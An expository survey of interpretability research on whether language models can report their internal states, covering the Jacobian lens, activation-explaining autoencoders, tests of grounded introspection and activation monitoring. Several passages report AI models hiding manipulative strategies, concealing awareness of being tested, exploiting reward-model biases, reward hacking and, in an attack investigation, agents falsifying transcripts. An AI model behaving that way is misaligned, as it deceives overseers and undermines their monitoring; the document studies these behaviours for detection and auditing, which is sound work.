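The logit lens treats every layer as if it were the last, which works badly in early layers because they encode concepts differently. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this with a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers, who work at Anthropic, calculated how a small change to the activations at position $t$ in a text would affect the final layer's vectors at that position and every later one, $t'$. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 texts:

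$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation vector, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the vector, $W_U$ gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later. The averaging matters because a single text might make a word likely for reasons specific to that text.

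The researchers tested whether these readings affect what the model says by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the reply, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the activations' component along the "Soccer" direction with one of equal size along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

Any vector associated with rugby might have done the same. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took concept vectors like those in Lindsey's injection experiment and split each into a part that 16 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equal-sized swap along the remainder. Even that 5% disappeared when the researchers held the lens directions at their normal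 values. A model's ability to report a concept therefore seems to depend on a small part of how it represents that concept.

The lens may also explain some wrong guesses in injection experiments. When the researchers began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant", and the lens already showed "elephant" while the model was reading the question. When they injected "lightning" into the question, the model named lightning, but the word did not appear earlier in its reply. So a guess that a behavioural test marks as wrong may still reflect something active in the model.

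### What the lens finds and what it misses

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2. As it wrote the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The output contained only the sentence. Asking for the answer afterwards would not have shown that the model did the calculation while copying, because it could have done it when asked.

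The method is also useful in auditing. In simulated situations, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output mentioned no such strategy. It sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model was being tested, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In two models deliberately given bad habits, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in the one that exploited the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in the one that tended to write malicious code.

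A list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other or to the model. "Trick" might refer to the model's own plan to trick someone, or to its suspicion that the user is trying to trick it. An auditor has to determine which from the context or by intervening.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when they asked which part of speech would come next. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Asking about an internal state can also change what the model is ready to report, so an evaluator cannot assume that the same state was present before the question.

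Other limits are technical. The basic lens covers only words that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to text positions that distort the average. Their version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the basic lens does.

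Another tool describes a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model under study to turn an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewarded both copies for accurate reconstruction.

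The reward doesn't directly require the description to be true, because if the second copy ignores a detail, getting it wrong doesn't lower the first copy's reward. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped them find cases where the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so.

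### Holding information and reporting it

A decoder can succeed at a task even when the model's own answers are wrong. In Rubin and colleagues' test, the decoder was a classifier that could identify an altered sentence long before OLMo 3 could. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier because it learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model received no examples.

The model's accuracy also depends on which layer's activations the researchers change. The finished base model named the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they changed activations at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they changed them at layer 6 of 64. An evaluator who tested only layer 6 would have underestimated the model's ability. Both figures come from large changes, four times as long as a typical activation vector.

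In a network with random weights, the trace of a disturbance can also last for some time, even if nobody asks the network about it. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed such a network even more strongly, a classifier could still identify the altered sentence 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens of text, compared with 10.9% when they had altered nothing.

When a trained model answers correctly, it may be using a different trace from the one the classifier found. To find out, researchers would have to remove the classifier's trace and see whether the model's answers got worse. Rubin and colleagues did not show that the answers depend on that trace, and they conclude that locating a disturbance does not require any broader ability to inspect one's own processing.

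### Whether the report and the decision share a cause

Atkinson and colleagues propose a way to test whether a report comes from the process it describes. They call a report "introspection" only if it is both accurate and grounded, where "grounded" means that it comes from that process. Their evidence of grounding is that the report shares computation with the decision it describes.

The researchers began with Qwen3-32B at two stages of the random-weights experiment. The model chose well at both stages but reported its preferences accurately only at the later one. They trained small adapters on the model from each stage, each adapter for one new character. They then kept 32 pairs, with one adapter from each stage, in which both adapters made good choices but only the later-stage one reported its preferences accurately.

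For each adapter, they gradually increased its effect from zero to full strength and estimated how much each component contributed to the change in the model's answers. They did this once for choices and once for reports, which gave two long lists of contributions, $a_{\text{choice}}$ and $a_{\text{report}}$. They compared the lists by their cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{a_{\text{choice}} \cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\lVert a_{\text{choice}} \rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{report}} \rVert}$$

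The similarity is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions, and 0 if the two lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, layer 38 contributed most to both the reports and the choices. In the inaccurate models, layer 38 contributed most to the reports and layer 49 to the choices.

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and tested the other task. The accurate models needed 8–12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of an adapter's effect.

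The difference in layers suggests that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. A separate experiment by Atkinson and colleagues supports this. Qwen3-14B reported its preferences badly after they trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

The similarity score is not yet reliable enough to identify an individual model as accurate. The accurate models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so if they followed a bell curve, about one in six would fall below the inaccurate models' average. All the accurate models came from the later training stage, so this comparison alone cannot show whether their scores reflect accurate reporting or other effects of longer training.

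Shared computation is also a weaker requirement than second-order computation. Wang and colleagues proposed that a single representation of risk causes both the risky choices and the reports, which would satisfy the requirement for shared computation. Shared computation is more useful against the objection that the model has merely stored a separate fact about itself, because such a fact would probably involve different components from those that produce the choices.

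Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of shared states using a different method. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the associated concepts from its activations largely reversed the improvement. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants reports to be connected to behaviour, but it is also an example of Blandfort and Pawar's fixed-point problem.

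### Training a model to explain its activations

Researchers can also use internal measurements as an answer key and train a model to describe what they find. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given feature? The model receives the feature's vector in place of a word and has to describe it. The reference descriptions come from an existing interpretability tool.
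- How would the output change if certain activations were replaced with those from another prompt? The researchers make the replacement to find out.
- How would the answer change without a hint in the prompt? Here they run the model with and without the hint.

They trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, and another model scored how closely the descriptions matched the references.

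| Model that learned to describe Llama-3.1-8B | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant version | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with prior training in converting the vectors | 74.1 |

Being the same model gave no advantage over being a close relative on this measure. Binder and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison, and the result supports the objection that similarity between models can produce an apparent own-model advantage. The larger Llama also did much better once it had learned to convert the smaller model's vectors into its own format, so part of its disadvantage came from the difference in format.

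Self-explanation did require less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71–89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen reached only 24–66% of its own, lower final scores. The researchers' claim that self-explanation is about a hundred times more data-efficient is relative to a simpler baseline, which copies the description of the most similar feature in the training data. Even so, needing less data could be useful, since reference descriptions are expensive to produce.

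On questions about hints, Qwen3-8B described the effect on its own answers exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same target. The two models showed no own-model advantage in Karvonen and colleagues' swap test, which used other changes to prompts. A model may work out its answer to a multiple-choice question while reading it, which would help more with hints than with longer tasks.

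In all three tasks, training changed the model giving the explanations but not the model being explained, so even "self-explanation" meant describing the model as it was before training. Li, Guo and colleagues warn against relying on such descriptions in high-stakes cases without checking them with more rigorous methods.

### Why a signal is not yet a self-model

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, trained classifiers to detect this signal. The classifiers could make a good alarm for reward hacking, but the word "know" in the title is too strong, because a signal can accompany a behaviour without representing it.

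Researchers could test what such a signal represents by having the model read a record of another system's reward hacking. If the same signal appeared, it would more likely represent cheating in general than the model's own conduct. They could also strengthen the signal and check whether the model became more likely to admit cheating. Neither result would matter much to a company that only wants to detect cheating when it happens.

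Decoders also depend on information from outside the activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most interpretability tools for detection and control need a dictionary of features or labelled examples. The labels often come from behaviour or from the prompt, and any mistake in them can pass into the decoder. Atkinson and colleagues had to compare reports with choices to tell whether their similarity score separated accurate models from inaccurate ones. Researchers have to validate an internal measure in cases where they can check behaviour, although it may later work in cases where they cannot.

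### Access and use in monitoring

Many outside evaluators cannot examine activations. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out better forgeries. The investigators also could not question the main model involved.

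Access to activations might not have settled the matter. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which said in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. But without access, nobody could try to settle it that way. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators access to its internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

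Developers increasingly want internal measurements because a model's written reasoning may reveal less of what it does. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months.

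Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. According to its *Technical primer* (2026), many techniques are new, and researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

### One question and three methods

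Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can tell when a hint will change its answer. The model answers each of 200 exam questions with and without a hint, and the hints change 100 of its answers. In separate conversations, the evaluator asks the model whether each hint would change its answer. The figures in the table are invented.

| Method | Possible result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
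|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | The model is right on 80% of questions. A second model with the same training data about it is right on 65%. | The model predicts itself better than that outsider does. | Whether a close relative would do equally well, and how the model reaches its answer |
| Internal probe | A classifier that reads the activations is right on 95%. One that reads only the prompt is right on 70%. | The activations hold information about the coming change that the second classifier did not find in the text. | Whether the model uses this information in its report |
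| Intervention | The evaluator weakens a direction that makes the model follow hints. Hints now change 10% of its answers instead of 50%, and its "yes" reports fall from 50% to 15%. | The behaviour and the report both depend on something the intervention altered. | Whether one common state drives both, or the intervention affected each separately |

If the "yes" reports had stayed at 50% after the intervention, they would probably have been based on how persuasive the hints looked. If the reports had changed but the behaviour had not, the evaluator would have altered only how the model answers questions about hints.

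A fall in both still needs controls. The evaluator could ask unrelated yes-or-no questions to check for a general shift towards "no", and ask whether the same hint would change another model's answer. If "yes" answers about the other model fell equally, the intervention might have changed the model's view of hints in general. If they stayed the same, the case for self-knowledge would be stronger, but the model could still have reached its report by self-simulation, without any second-order computation.
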